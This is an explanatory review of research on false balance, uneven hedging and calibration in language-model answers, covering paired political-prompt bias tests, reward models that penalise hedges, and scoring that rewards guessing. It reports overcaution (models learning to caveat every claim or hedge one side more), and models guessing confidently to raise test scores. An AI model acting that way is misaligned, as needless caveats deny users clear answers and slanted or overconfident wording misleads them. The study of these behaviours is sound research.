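Whether an answer should present several views depends on the kind of question. Presenting two sides as equal misrepresents the evidence on a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism. When the evidence doesn't yet clearly favour one answer, a reader who hears only one will think the matter is closed. The Chicago economists were split almost evenly on whether a higher minimum wage would reduce jobs for low-skilled workers, but a sentence for each side would leave out the 27% who were uncertain.

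Some open questions need more than two views. Physicists still debate why certain materials conduct electricity without resistance at relatively high temperatures. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used a language model to analyse the research and found that the consensus differs between families of materials and changes over time. A good summary would therefore match each explanation to the materials for which it has support, instead of presenting two opposing sides.

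Disputes about values are different because more evidence may not settle them. Whether people with criminal convictions should be able to vote depends partly on what you think punishment is for. Giving the main arguments helps readers decide by their own values. Being even-handed about values may also help a model keep readers' trust on facts. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), warning people that the model favoured the other political party made it less effective at correcting their misconceptions.

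Models don't draw these distinctions consistently. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that they tended to avoid a yes or no on abortion and LGBT rights and gave more balanced answers. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), 63.4% of model essays on two-sided debates took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of essays by people. But in *MillStone* (2025), models took the same side almost every time on net neutrality and voting by people with felony convictions, as they did on climate change. Treating a dispute over values as settled is the opposite of false balance, so a general instruction to be more or less balanced would fix one mistake and make the other worse.

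Many questions also combine facts and values. "Should schools require vaccination?" depends on how well vaccines work and how safe they are, but also on how much weight to give parents' choice. An answer can state the medical findings plainly and still give several views on the requirement.

A model or its developer has to decide which findings count as settled, and either can get this wrong. Giving two positions equal space doesn't avoid that risk, because it also implies a judgment about the evidence. Stating the basis for calling a finding settled is better, because readers can then check it.

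### Rewriting a falsely balanced answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether humans are causing global warming, and it answers:

> Many scientists believe that human activity is warming the planet. Others argue that natural causes, such as changes in the sun, are responsible. The debate is ongoing, and it is important to consider both perspectives.

The first two sentences are true, but together they suggest an even split, and the third confirms it. A better answer would be:

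> Yes. Human activity, mainly burning fossil fuels, has caused most of the warming since 1950, and about 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. A few point to the sun, but satellite measurements since the late 1970s show no rise in its output that could explain the warming. Scientists are less sure how much warmer the planet will get for a given amount of carbon dioxide. People who accept the science disagree about how much to spend on limiting the warming, which is partly a question of values.

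The new version still mentions disagreement, but states what each disagreement is about. It includes the sceptics' argument and the main reason it fails. Koehler's results suggest that even this mention could make some readers underestimate the consensus, so a shorter answer should drop the sentence about the sun before it drops the 97% figure.

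## Unequal hedging between sides, topics and languages

False balance occurs within a single answer, but caveats can also mislead when a model spreads them unevenly across many answers. Suppose the evidence for ten left-wing policies is as strong as the evidence for ten right-wing ones, but a chatbot writes "the long-term effects are not fully known" about two of the left-wing policies and eight of the right-wing ones. The caveat is true all ten times, so a fact-checker looking at any one answer would find nothing wrong. Someone who read all 20 would probably conclude that the right-wing policies have weaker evidence.

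OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* notes that bias can appear in an answer's style or selection of evidence even when the individual facts are correct. Few people ask a chatbot the same question about both parties, so most users see only one side of the comparison. Researchers therefore ask both versions of the question and compare the answers.

### Paired political prompts

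Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call such patterns covert political bias. Most of the team works at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. They list 38 techniques that can tilt an answer without an open statement of opinion, and several involve caveats:

- hedging facts that are awkward for one side while stating convenient facts flatly
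- demanding rigorous proof and caveats only for claims that support one side
- calling a matter complex only when the conclusion is unwelcome
- making a point and immediately weakening it with "but" or "although"

To look for these, the researchers made 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles on the left and the right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They combined each pair with five forms of request and the words "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", which gave 1,000 pairs of requests. One pair asks for evidence that veganism is good and evidence that the carnivore diet is good.

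GPT-5.5 then read both answers in a pair together and scored the difference in treatment from 0 (no bias) to 2 (frequent bias). The average, converted to a percentage, is the sentiment consistency score. GPT-5.5 also read each answer separately and scored it from 0 (unhelpful) to 2 (helpful). The average of these scores is called the helpfulness consistency score, which is a little misleading because it measures how helpful the answers are overall, not how consistent they are. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets the same score as a model that partly helps both.

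| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

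A slight difference in every pair would produce a sentiment score of 50%, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of the pairs were biased. The judge also considered all 38 techniques at once, so the score doesn't measure how much of the difference came from hedges. Scores also depended heavily on how the request was worded. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% when the request began "Argue that" and 18.0% when it began "Tell me how".

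### Why uniform caution isn't enough

A model could treat both sides identically by telling every user that the subject is complex and that people disagree. It would score close to perfect on sentiment consistency because its answers would not differ, but close to zero on helpfulness because it would never do what the user asked. Claude 3 Opus comes nearest to this, with the highest sentiment score and the lowest helpfulness score of all the models that Phan and colleagues tested without applying their own training.

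A model can also fail in the opposite way, by arguing enthusiastically for whatever the user suggests. Such a model scores well on helpfulness but badly on sentiment, because each answer is slanted towards the view suggested in the request.

The researchers also tested the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, uses on its Claude website to tell the model to be even-handed. Adding this prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 raised sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%. Many fully helpful answers became partly helpful, and the average of the two scores hardly changed.

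Neither score depends on whether a caveat is warranted. The helpfulness judge accepts one brief caveat but lowers the score of an answer with several, even if all are true. If a user asks for evidence that an untested diet is good for them, an answer that explains how little research there is could score worse than one that lists enthusiastic anecdotes with names and dates.

### Training on both scores

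Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to improve both scores at once. Their method, Political Consistency Training, uses reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. They used about 500 prompts for each goal.

The helpfulness prompts were questions about how good or bad a position, policy or person was. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each answer, with rewards from −4 for the least helpful, such as refusals, to 2 for the most helpful.

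The sentiment prompts simply asked the model to tell the user about a topic. Gemini had already written two answers to each of these prompts, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. It then judged where the new answer fell between them:

reward = points for balance × points for helpfulness

An answer at the midpoint gets 4 points for balance, one that leans slightly gets 2, and one that leans as far as either slanted example gets 1. A helpful answer gets 3 points for helpfulness, a fence-sitting one gets 1, and a broken one gets 0. The two scores are multiplied, so a balanced and helpful answer gets 12. A balanced but fence-sitting answer gets 4, less than the 6 for a helpful answer with a slight lean, so the model can't get much reward by hedging everything.

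Training raised sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The trained model had the best average score with each of four judges, although its sentiment score was lower, at 45.2%, when DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge. Two of the test's five request forms closely resembled the training prompts, but scores also rose on the others. On a separate test by Anthropic, the share of answers that volunteered opposing views rose from 39% to 43%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from removing caveats altogether.

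The midpoint between two slanted answers may not match the evidence. If research clearly favours one answer's claims, an accurate answer will be closer to it and lose reward. Phan and colleagues say their method affects only contested framing and leaves consensus positions alone, but the sentiment judge compares the answer with two slanted examples, not with an independent grading of the evidence.

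### Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an older test built on the same idea. It has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair approaches one issue from opposing sides, for example by asking for a persuasive essay on Democratic and on Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria:

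- even-handedness: whether both sides got similarly helpful answers
- opposing perspectives: how much an answer hedged or gave counterarguments
- refusals: whether the model declined to help

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers with opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – |
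| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Grok 4 and Llama 4 gave opposing perspectives about equally often, but Llama 4 was far less even-handed. How much a model hedges overall is therefore a poor measure of how fairly it treats the two sides.

The hedging figure can't show a gap between the sides either. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader rates each answer from 1 (a clear, direct argument) to 5 (so hedged that the position is hard to find). An answer counts as hedged at 4 or 5, and the reported rate is an average over both sides. A model that hedges 35% of its answers on each side therefore gets the same rate as one that hedges 70% on one side and none on the other. Publishing a rate for each side would show any gap. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives even-handedness scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, but no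 hedging rates by side.

Opus 4.7 scored only 39.3% on sentiment consistency, but 90% when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test themselves. The scores probably differ mainly because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's grader checks for comparable help and accepts differences in content, while the sentiment judge checks for any asymmetry in framing.

The two groups also disagree about whether hedging is desirable. Anthropic takes a higher rate of opposing perspectives as a sign that a model considers counterarguments more often. Phan and colleagues use a helpfulness judge that counts extensive counterarguments as a failure to do what the user asked. Both can be right, depending on the request. Someone who wants a persuasive essay usually knows it will be one-sided, but someone who asks what the research shows needs to hear about its weaknesses.

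### How far to trust the judges

All of these scores depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as hedged or fair. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, compared with 85% in a similar test with human graders. But most pairs are even-handed, so high agreement is easy to reach. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer acknowledged that the issue was complex but did not do what the user had asked.

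GPT-5 also appears to have labeled more answers as hedged than Claude did. To match GPT-5's verdicts, Anthropic had to count an answer as hedged whenever Claude put the probability of hedging at 10% or more, instead of the usual 50%. A figure such as 35% therefore depends partly on which model grades the answers.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested whether models keep such verdicts when challenged. Nine models graded hedging in 50 of Anthropic's pairs, and the researchers then challenged their verdicts for ten turns. When the researchers insisted that three independent reviewers disagreed, the models changed 54.0% of their yes-or-no verdicts. On the five-point scale, 31.6% of ratings moved by at least two points. Averaged over several kinds of challenge, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its yes-or-no verdicts on hedging and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 12.5%.

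These rates overstate the problem for an ordinary evaluation, where nobody argues with the judge. The researchers had also deliberately picked borderline cases. When they only repeated the question or made changes that shouldn't matter, the judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts, averaged over all the study's tasks. Random changes of that size largely cancel out over a thousand pairs. A judge that consistently notices hedges more readily on one side would be a bigger problem, because its errors would all be in the same direction.

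### Arguing for and against in 16 languages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap in hedging between two sides. The researchers had 11 models write news articles, editorials and reports for and against 14 subjects, including immigration, healthcare and public transport, in 16 languages. Gemini 3 Flash compared 12,318 pairs and rated how much each answer hedged, using Anthropic's scale from 1 to 5.

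Answers on the "con" side, which argued against something, were hedged more by an average of 0.43 points. The gap ran in the same direction for every model and every language:

| | Smallest gap | Average | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By model | 0.11 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.43 | 0.88 (Aya Expanse 32B) |
| By language | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

The gaps were large in English and German and small in Swahili and Japanese. The models also refused con requests 2.86 times as often as pro requests, although refusals were rare and came mostly from three models. The judge graded 14.5% of the pairs as uneven, and nearly all of those favoured the pro side. Uneven pairs were most common for gender, immigration and climate change.

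"Con" covers arguments against democratic governance and medical services as well as gender policies, so it doesn't correspond to one political party. Some of these positions are hard to defend, and an article against medical services may well deserve more caveats than one in favour. The average gap of 0.43 could therefore reflect such caution, bias or both.

The differences between models are more informative, because all 11 received requests from the same set. The evidence therefore can't explain why Aya hedged the con side 0.88 points more than the pro side, while Gemini hedged it only 0.11 points more. At least one of those gaps must misrepresent how much additional caution the con side needs. The evidence about climate change doesn't depend on the language of the question either, but differences between languages could also come from the translations, or from a judge that recognises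 hedges more easily in English than in Swahili. Three candidate judges agreed only moderately on hedging, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.73, and the researchers did not compare the chosen judge's ratings with those of human readers.

Some requests were also ambiguous because the researchers built them by inserting words into fixed sentences. This could produce a request to "prepare a report opposing climate change". The researchers intended the con side to oppose environmental policies, but most people would read that request as a call to support them.

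A single pair of answers is weak evidence of how a model treats two sides, because answers also vary with the exact wording of the prompt. In a separate analysis, Amayuelas and colleagues asked the models for neutral passages and estimated where each one fell between the same model's arguments for and against. Differences between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language made up 88% of the total variation, mostly because the prompts differed. Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model.

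### Keeping the evidence the same

A study of election information came closer to controlling the evidence. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, asked three models where parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They supplied a passage about the party's position, based on official voting guides, and varied whether it was clear, vague, contradictory or irrelevant to the question. An answer lost points for sounding certain when the passage was vague and for sounding doubtful when it was clear.

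When passages were clear, the models treated the German parties almost equally, scoring between 94% and 99%. When the relevant passage was missing, they usually said so, but when it was vague, they pointed out its limits in only 61% of the German cases. The differences between parties also grew. When the passage was missing, Qwen3.6 Flash scored 28 percentage points lower for Die Linke, a left-wing party, than for the others, because it often answered from memory.

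The researchers then replaced the party's name with a label such as "Party A" and left the passage unchanged. With vague passages, this slightly improved the accuracy and calibration of answers about most parties, but for BSW, a party founded in 2024, the scores of GPT-5.4 and Qwen clearly fell. Only the name had changed, so it must have made the difference, perhaps by prompting the model to draw on its training data about the party. Language models scored the answers without human checks, and BSW had usable passages for only 17 of the 38 issues.

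### When unequal hedging is fair

A claim with weaker support should carry more caveats, so a gap between two sides isn't proof of bias. Suppose a model adds a caveat to 10% of strongly supported claims and 80% of weakly supported ones, whichever side they favour. In a test, 70% of the left's claims and 30% of the right's happen to be strongly supported. The shares with a caveat are then

left: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%

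right: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 80% = 59%

The gap is 28 points, although the model treats equally supported claims the same way. The model could close the gap only by adding caveats to strong claims on the left or dropping them from weak claims on the right. Training for equal treatment could reward either change.

Claims that contradict each other are especially hard to match for evidential support. In Good's measure, evidence that adds 20 decibans to a factual claim subtracts 20 from its denial, so the two can have equal support only when the evidence is evenly balanced.

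In the University of Chicago's poll of economists, 93% agreed that a carbon tax is the cheaper way to cut emissions, but they were split on whether a higher minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed). The carbon tax claim tends to appeal to the left and the minimum wage claim to the right. A good answer would state the carbon tax claim plainly and hedge the minimum wage claim. Anyone who counted only hedges would mistake this for left-wing bias.

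A better comparison for the carbon tax is the claim that letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers. It appeals more to supporters of free markets, and 86% of the economists agreed with it. With expert agreement standing in for the evidence, the two claims are close to an evidence-matched pair, meaning two claims with equal reference support that differ in topic, political side or language. Now suppose a chatbot writes:

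> A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel economy standards.
>
> Letting taxis charge more at busy times may benefit consumers, although critics say it is unfair to people on low incomes.

The caveat about fairness is reasonable, but a carbon tax can also burden low-income people more, and the first sentence has no such caveat. The "may" is harder to defend, because a seven-point difference in expert agreement is too small to justify hedging only one of the claims. If the same uneven hedging appeared across many matched pairs, the strength of the evidence would no longer explain it.

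For a fair comparison, both requests should also call for the same kind of answer, in equally clear wording. The model's knowledge of the two subjects should be about equal, because a caveat about gaps in that knowledge can be justified even when the evidence is strong. Comparing one claim across languages keeps the evidence the same, but the translations still need to state the claim equally strongly.

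The published tests match other things:

| Test | What the paired requests share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Wording, and the subjects' roles in politics | Evidence for each subject |
| Anthropic | The issue and the type of task | Evidence for each position |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | The topic and the sentence pattern | Evidence for and against |
| Peters and colleagues, with names removed | The question and the supplied passage | What the model remembers about the party |

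Phan and colleagues pair meditation with prayer, which can reveal a difference in tone between a model's answers. Checking whether the caveats in the two answers are fair would require choosing a specific claim about each practice, such as an effect on anxiety, and grading the evidence for both claims before reading the answers.

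## How training rewards and penalises hedges

When two models hedge their answers to the same request differently, the difference must come from how their developers built them. Preference training is a likely cause, and it could lead models to leave out hedges that readers need or to add unnecessary ones.

### Early evidence from preference data

*Relying on the Unreliable* compared models before and after preference training. The original GPT-3 and a version trained only on example answers used hedges more often than expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain". The version with preference training did the reverse.

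The researchers then looked at four public datasets of paired preferred and rejected texts, of the kind used to train reward models. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95%, against 2.72%), so raters favoured plain statements over both hedges and emphasis.

These differences are small. A text that contains a hedge has about a 47% chance of being the preferred one. The hedge may not have caused the rejection, because writers may hedge more when their answers are poor.

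A reward model trained on these datasets reacted much more strongly, giving average scores of 4.03 to plain openings, 0.82 to openings that expressed certainty and −1.86 to hedged ones. Under the usual interpretation of reward scores, the gap of almost six points implies that people would choose the plain opening over the hedged one more than 99% of the time. But the researchers scored only the openings, such as "I think it's", without the rest of the answer. Reward models are rarely trained on such fragments, so the scores may exaggerate the penalty for hedging in a complete answer.

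### Rewarding stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They made two copies of each response that differed only in stated confidence, one ending with a confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the response was the worse one of its pair.

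One of their remedies changes the reward during training. It scores the answer without its confidence statement, then compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the average answer scores 2 and the model states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 3 earns a reward of 3.8 if the stated confidence is 0.9 and 2.2 if it is 0.1. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.8 at 0.1. The model therefore gains by stating high confidence only when its answer is better than average. The method needs no answer key, but it relies on the reward model to give good answers higher scores, so it would also reward high confidence in a well-written falsehood that scored above average.

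With this change, the calibration error of a Llama 3 model on common-sense questions fell to about 5 percentage points, compared with 17 after ordinary preference training. Accuracy hardly changed. The model's stated confidence was closer to its average accuracy, but it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.58 in both cases).

The Llama 3 results from Leng and colleagues don't support their further claim that ordinary preference training made calibration worse. The calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons with the model from before preference training. Accuracy rose in all nine, which can lower the error even if the model is just as overconfident in what it states. For example, a model that always gives its confidence as 95% has an error of 23 points when it gets 72% of questions right, but 19 points when it gets 76% right. For Mistral 7B, the other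 model they trained, the error rose slightly on five of the six question sets when the model answered directly.

### Hedging the right answer

Newer reward models still penalise hedges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model in a public ranking, on school mathematics, academic subjects, general facts and a mixture of reasoning tasks. A reward model is accurate if it scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. The researchers measured how far accuracy fell when the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the incorrect one had no hedge.

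It fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The last column shows the loss after a correction that the researchers made to the reward models:

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge (points) | Loss after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |

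On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, the top-ranked model, scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. DeBERTa, the reward model that *Relying on the Unreliable* had tested, lost the least accuracy here, but its accuracy was only about 50%, or chance, even without hedges.

The reward models also tended to score a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on the general fact questions, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time. Training on preferences therefore doesn't always produce a penalty for hedging.

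### Correcting the reward model

A reward model turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and calculates the score from that list. To find out how the list represents hedging, Fein and colleagues gave each reward model the same answers with and without the hedge. They averaged the lists for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that points from unhedged answers to hedged ones. They then removed that direction from the list h for every new answer:

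corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far h extends in the hedging direction. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected list is (0, 4). Two answers whose lists differed only in the first number would now get the same score.

The correction removed almost all of the penalty, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, stayed at 70.1%. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B almost always scored the unhedged version of a correct answer to an academic question above the hedged version, whether or not it could pick out that answer from the alternatives. Afterwards, it did so for 65.4% of the questions it got right but only 33.7% of those it got wrong, so it now tended to score hedged versions higher on the questions it got wrong.

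A similar correction for labels such as "confidence: high" worked less consistently. It raised the correlation between the model's preferred label and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the removed direction seems to have carried information about accuracy as well as bias.

The standard behind these tests is also open to question. Fein and colleagues say an unbiased reward model that is capable of a task should rank answers in this order:

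1. correct, without a hedge
2. correct, with a hedge
3. wrong, with a hedge
4. wrong, without a hedge

A reward that depends only on whether an answer is true works for school mathematics, but elsewhere it will sometimes favour a lucky guess over an accurate account of the evidence. Suppose a large trial next year shows that medical cannabis improves quality of life in people with insomnia. By this standard, the best answer today would be a flat statement that it does, although today's evidence can't support one.

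### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date each of the three times it was asked for the computer scientist Adam Kalai's birthday, though it was told to answer only if it knew. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess like this partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 points on average, so a model that always guesses will on average outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know.

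"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests and reports that nine use all-or-nothing marking. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but the rubric could still give "I don't know" a lower mark than a reasonable answer that contains invented facts.

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that an answer is right, then

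expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for a guess is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when p, its chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to say it doesn't know. With an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

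The argument better explains why models don't admit ignorance than why they don't hedge. "I'm not sure, but I think it's 7 March" still gives a date, and a marker who checks only the date will give it full credit if the date is right. Kalai and colleagues write that all-or-nothing marking gives no credit to answers that express uncertainty, but their proof covers only answers that abstain. When a program checks the result, as in tests of software repairs, the surrounding wording doesn't affect the score, so models are neither penalised for hedging nor rewarded for hedging in the right place.

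The paper also doesn't show by experiment that these tests made models guess more. Developers want to do well on public rankings, so they have a reason to choose training methods that raise scores, but how strongly this affects the finished models is unknown.

### Why a model might learn to add caveats

Other grading schemes could push a model towards caution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader deducts 0.05 points for an unnecessary caveat and 1 point for an overclaim, and that a caveat always prevents the larger deduction. Adding a caveat then raises the model's expected score whenever the answer would otherwise have more than a 5% chance of being marked as an overclaim.

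That chance depends on the grader as well as the evidence. Imagine that a grader who can't see the underlying studies would mark 60% of unhedged weak claims as overclaims, and also 8% of unhedged strong ones:

| Claim | Expected deduction without a caveat | Deduction with a superfluous caveat | Adding it pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 0.60 | 0.05 at most | Yes |
| Strong evidence | 0.08 | 0.05 | Yes |

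The grader is quite good at telling weak claims from strong ones, yet the model scores highest by adding a caveat to every claim. Readers then can't use the caveats to tell which claims are weak. If the grader deducted 0.2 points for a superfluous caveat instead, the model would do best by adding caveats only to the weak claims. The same would happen if the grader wrongly penalised only 2% of the strong claims. Larger penalties for overclaiming would make the problem worse, because even a small risk of a mistaken deduction would then justify a caveat.

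Evidence that real training works this way is indirect. In Liao and colleagues' study of defensive writing, AI reviewers gave higher scores to paragraphs with unsupported qualifications, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it used such scores to train its models.

Developers also have their own reasons for caution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a description of how its models should behave, listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A false medical claim is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a needless "see your doctor". A developer with that goal might therefore treat the false claim as the worse mistake, although the goal doesn't show that OpenAI rewarded needless caveats.

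The example answers a model learns from before preference training can also affect how it hedges. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) describes earlier research in which models tended to give a default "hedged" response to unfamiliar questions, and the form of that response depended on how the training examples had dealt with such questions. If those examples always recommend consulting a professional, for instance, a model might learn to do so whenever it lacks an answer.

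Preference training doesn't always remove hedges. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024), a model with preference training used a wider variety of hedges in its wrong answers than the version without it. The researchers also counted an average of 4.79 hedge words in responses to unanswerable questions and 1.67 in responses to answerable ones. Hedging was therefore related to whether a question had an answer, but the counts varied so much between responses that a single hedge is weak evidence that a question has none.

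Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section headed "Excessive uncertainty about experiences", which says that the model often hedges explicitly when asked about its own experiences. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes this section and considers whether training could have taught Claude to express doubts that it doesn't hold. Nobody can settle this by comparing the hedges with a systematic review, because there is no agreed evidence about a model's experiences.

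### The developers' published rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training, so its account of honesty can influence how Claude hedges.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the rules in its Model Spec around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found them similar overall, in philosophy and in practice.

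Both companies now rely more on general values and explanations than on long lists of rules. This suits caveats, because no one could list in advance which ones a particular answer needs. But it leaves more to the judgment of whoever grades the answers in training. Two graders who both value honesty could disagree about "may" in "exercise may reduce falls", with one deducting points for it and the other rewarding it as modest. Requiring a model to be truthful about its own uncertainty also doesn't settle how it should describe the evidence.

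### Training models to state their confidence

Researchers have also tried to reward accurate statements of confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give an answer and a numerical confidence after reasoning about a question. Their reward combines a point for a correct answer with the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the stated confidence and the result:

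reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if it says 60%, 0.27 if it says 90% and 0.20 if it says 100%. Whatever the true chance, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence matches it. The model also has no reason to choose a worse answer because it can be certain that answer is wrong, since the highest expected reward it can get rises with its chance of being right. Damani and colleagues report that the method improved both accuracy and calibration.

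A confidence score at the end of an answer doesn't correct overconfident wording before it. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, the 15 wrong answers will mislead its readers. DeVilling suggests plain statements when confidence is above 90%, a qualifier between 60% and 80%, and a prominent warning below 60%. The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't test this scheme.

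*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* sets a similar goal, which it calls faithfulness. The model should express its uncertainty in the answer itself. The paper scores how decisive each answer sounds instead of just sorting answers into hedged and unhedged, so "probably" and "I have no idea, but perhaps" would count as different degrees of doubt.

### When the model's confidence differs from the evidence

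Faithful wording shows readers how confident the model is, but that confidence may not match the evidence. Under DeVilling's scheme, a model that is 95% confident that cannabis improves quality of life in people with insomnia should say so plainly, although Cochrane's reviewers gave the evidence their lowest rating.

Training on correct answers can reduce such errors only where somebody knows the correct answer. Calculating a Brier score requires knowing whether a claim is true, and for a claim with very weak evidence, usually nobody does. Developers can easily collect questions about capital cities and school mathematics, but training on them does little to teach a model how to describe three small trials with conflicting results.

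One way round this is to ask the model how strong the evidence is. There is no reliable answer yet to "Does cannabis improve quality of life in people with insomnia?", but Cochrane's rating answers "How certain is the evidence that it does?" A model could then earn a high reward for being 95% confident that the evidence is very uncertain. Polzak and colleagues built the MedEvidence questions from Cochrane reviews, and these already include "uncertain effect" as a possible right answer.

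The choice of hedge also matters, because Kim and colleagues found that readers interpret "I'm not sure" and "it's unclear" differently. DeVilling's example of a qualifier begins "Based on available information, this appears to be correct". A reader would probably take that as a comment on the evidence, but the scheme would trigger it from the model's confidence alone. If the reward depends only on the degree of doubt, a model could learn to use hedges about its own confidence and hedges about the evidence interchangeably.

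### Causal claims that remain untested

These studies show that the scores used in training can favour one wording over another, but most don't show what the finished models learned from those scores. The models in *Relying on the Unreliable* may have differed in more than their preference training. Fein and colleagues didn't train any language models with their reward models, before or after removing the bias against hedges. Leng's and Damani's teams did train language models, but they measured numerical confidence rather than hedges in ordinary prose.

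The claim that safety training or cautious grading produces superfluous caveats has even less direct support. To test it, a developer could train copies of one model with graders that differ only in how much they deduct for a superfluous caveat, then ask each copy about well-supported and weakly supported claims. If the illustration with invented numbers is right, a small deduction would produce caveats on both kinds of claim, and a larger one would remove them mainly from the well-supported claims. The larger deduction could also remove some caveats that the weakly supported claims need.

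## How to measure the distortion

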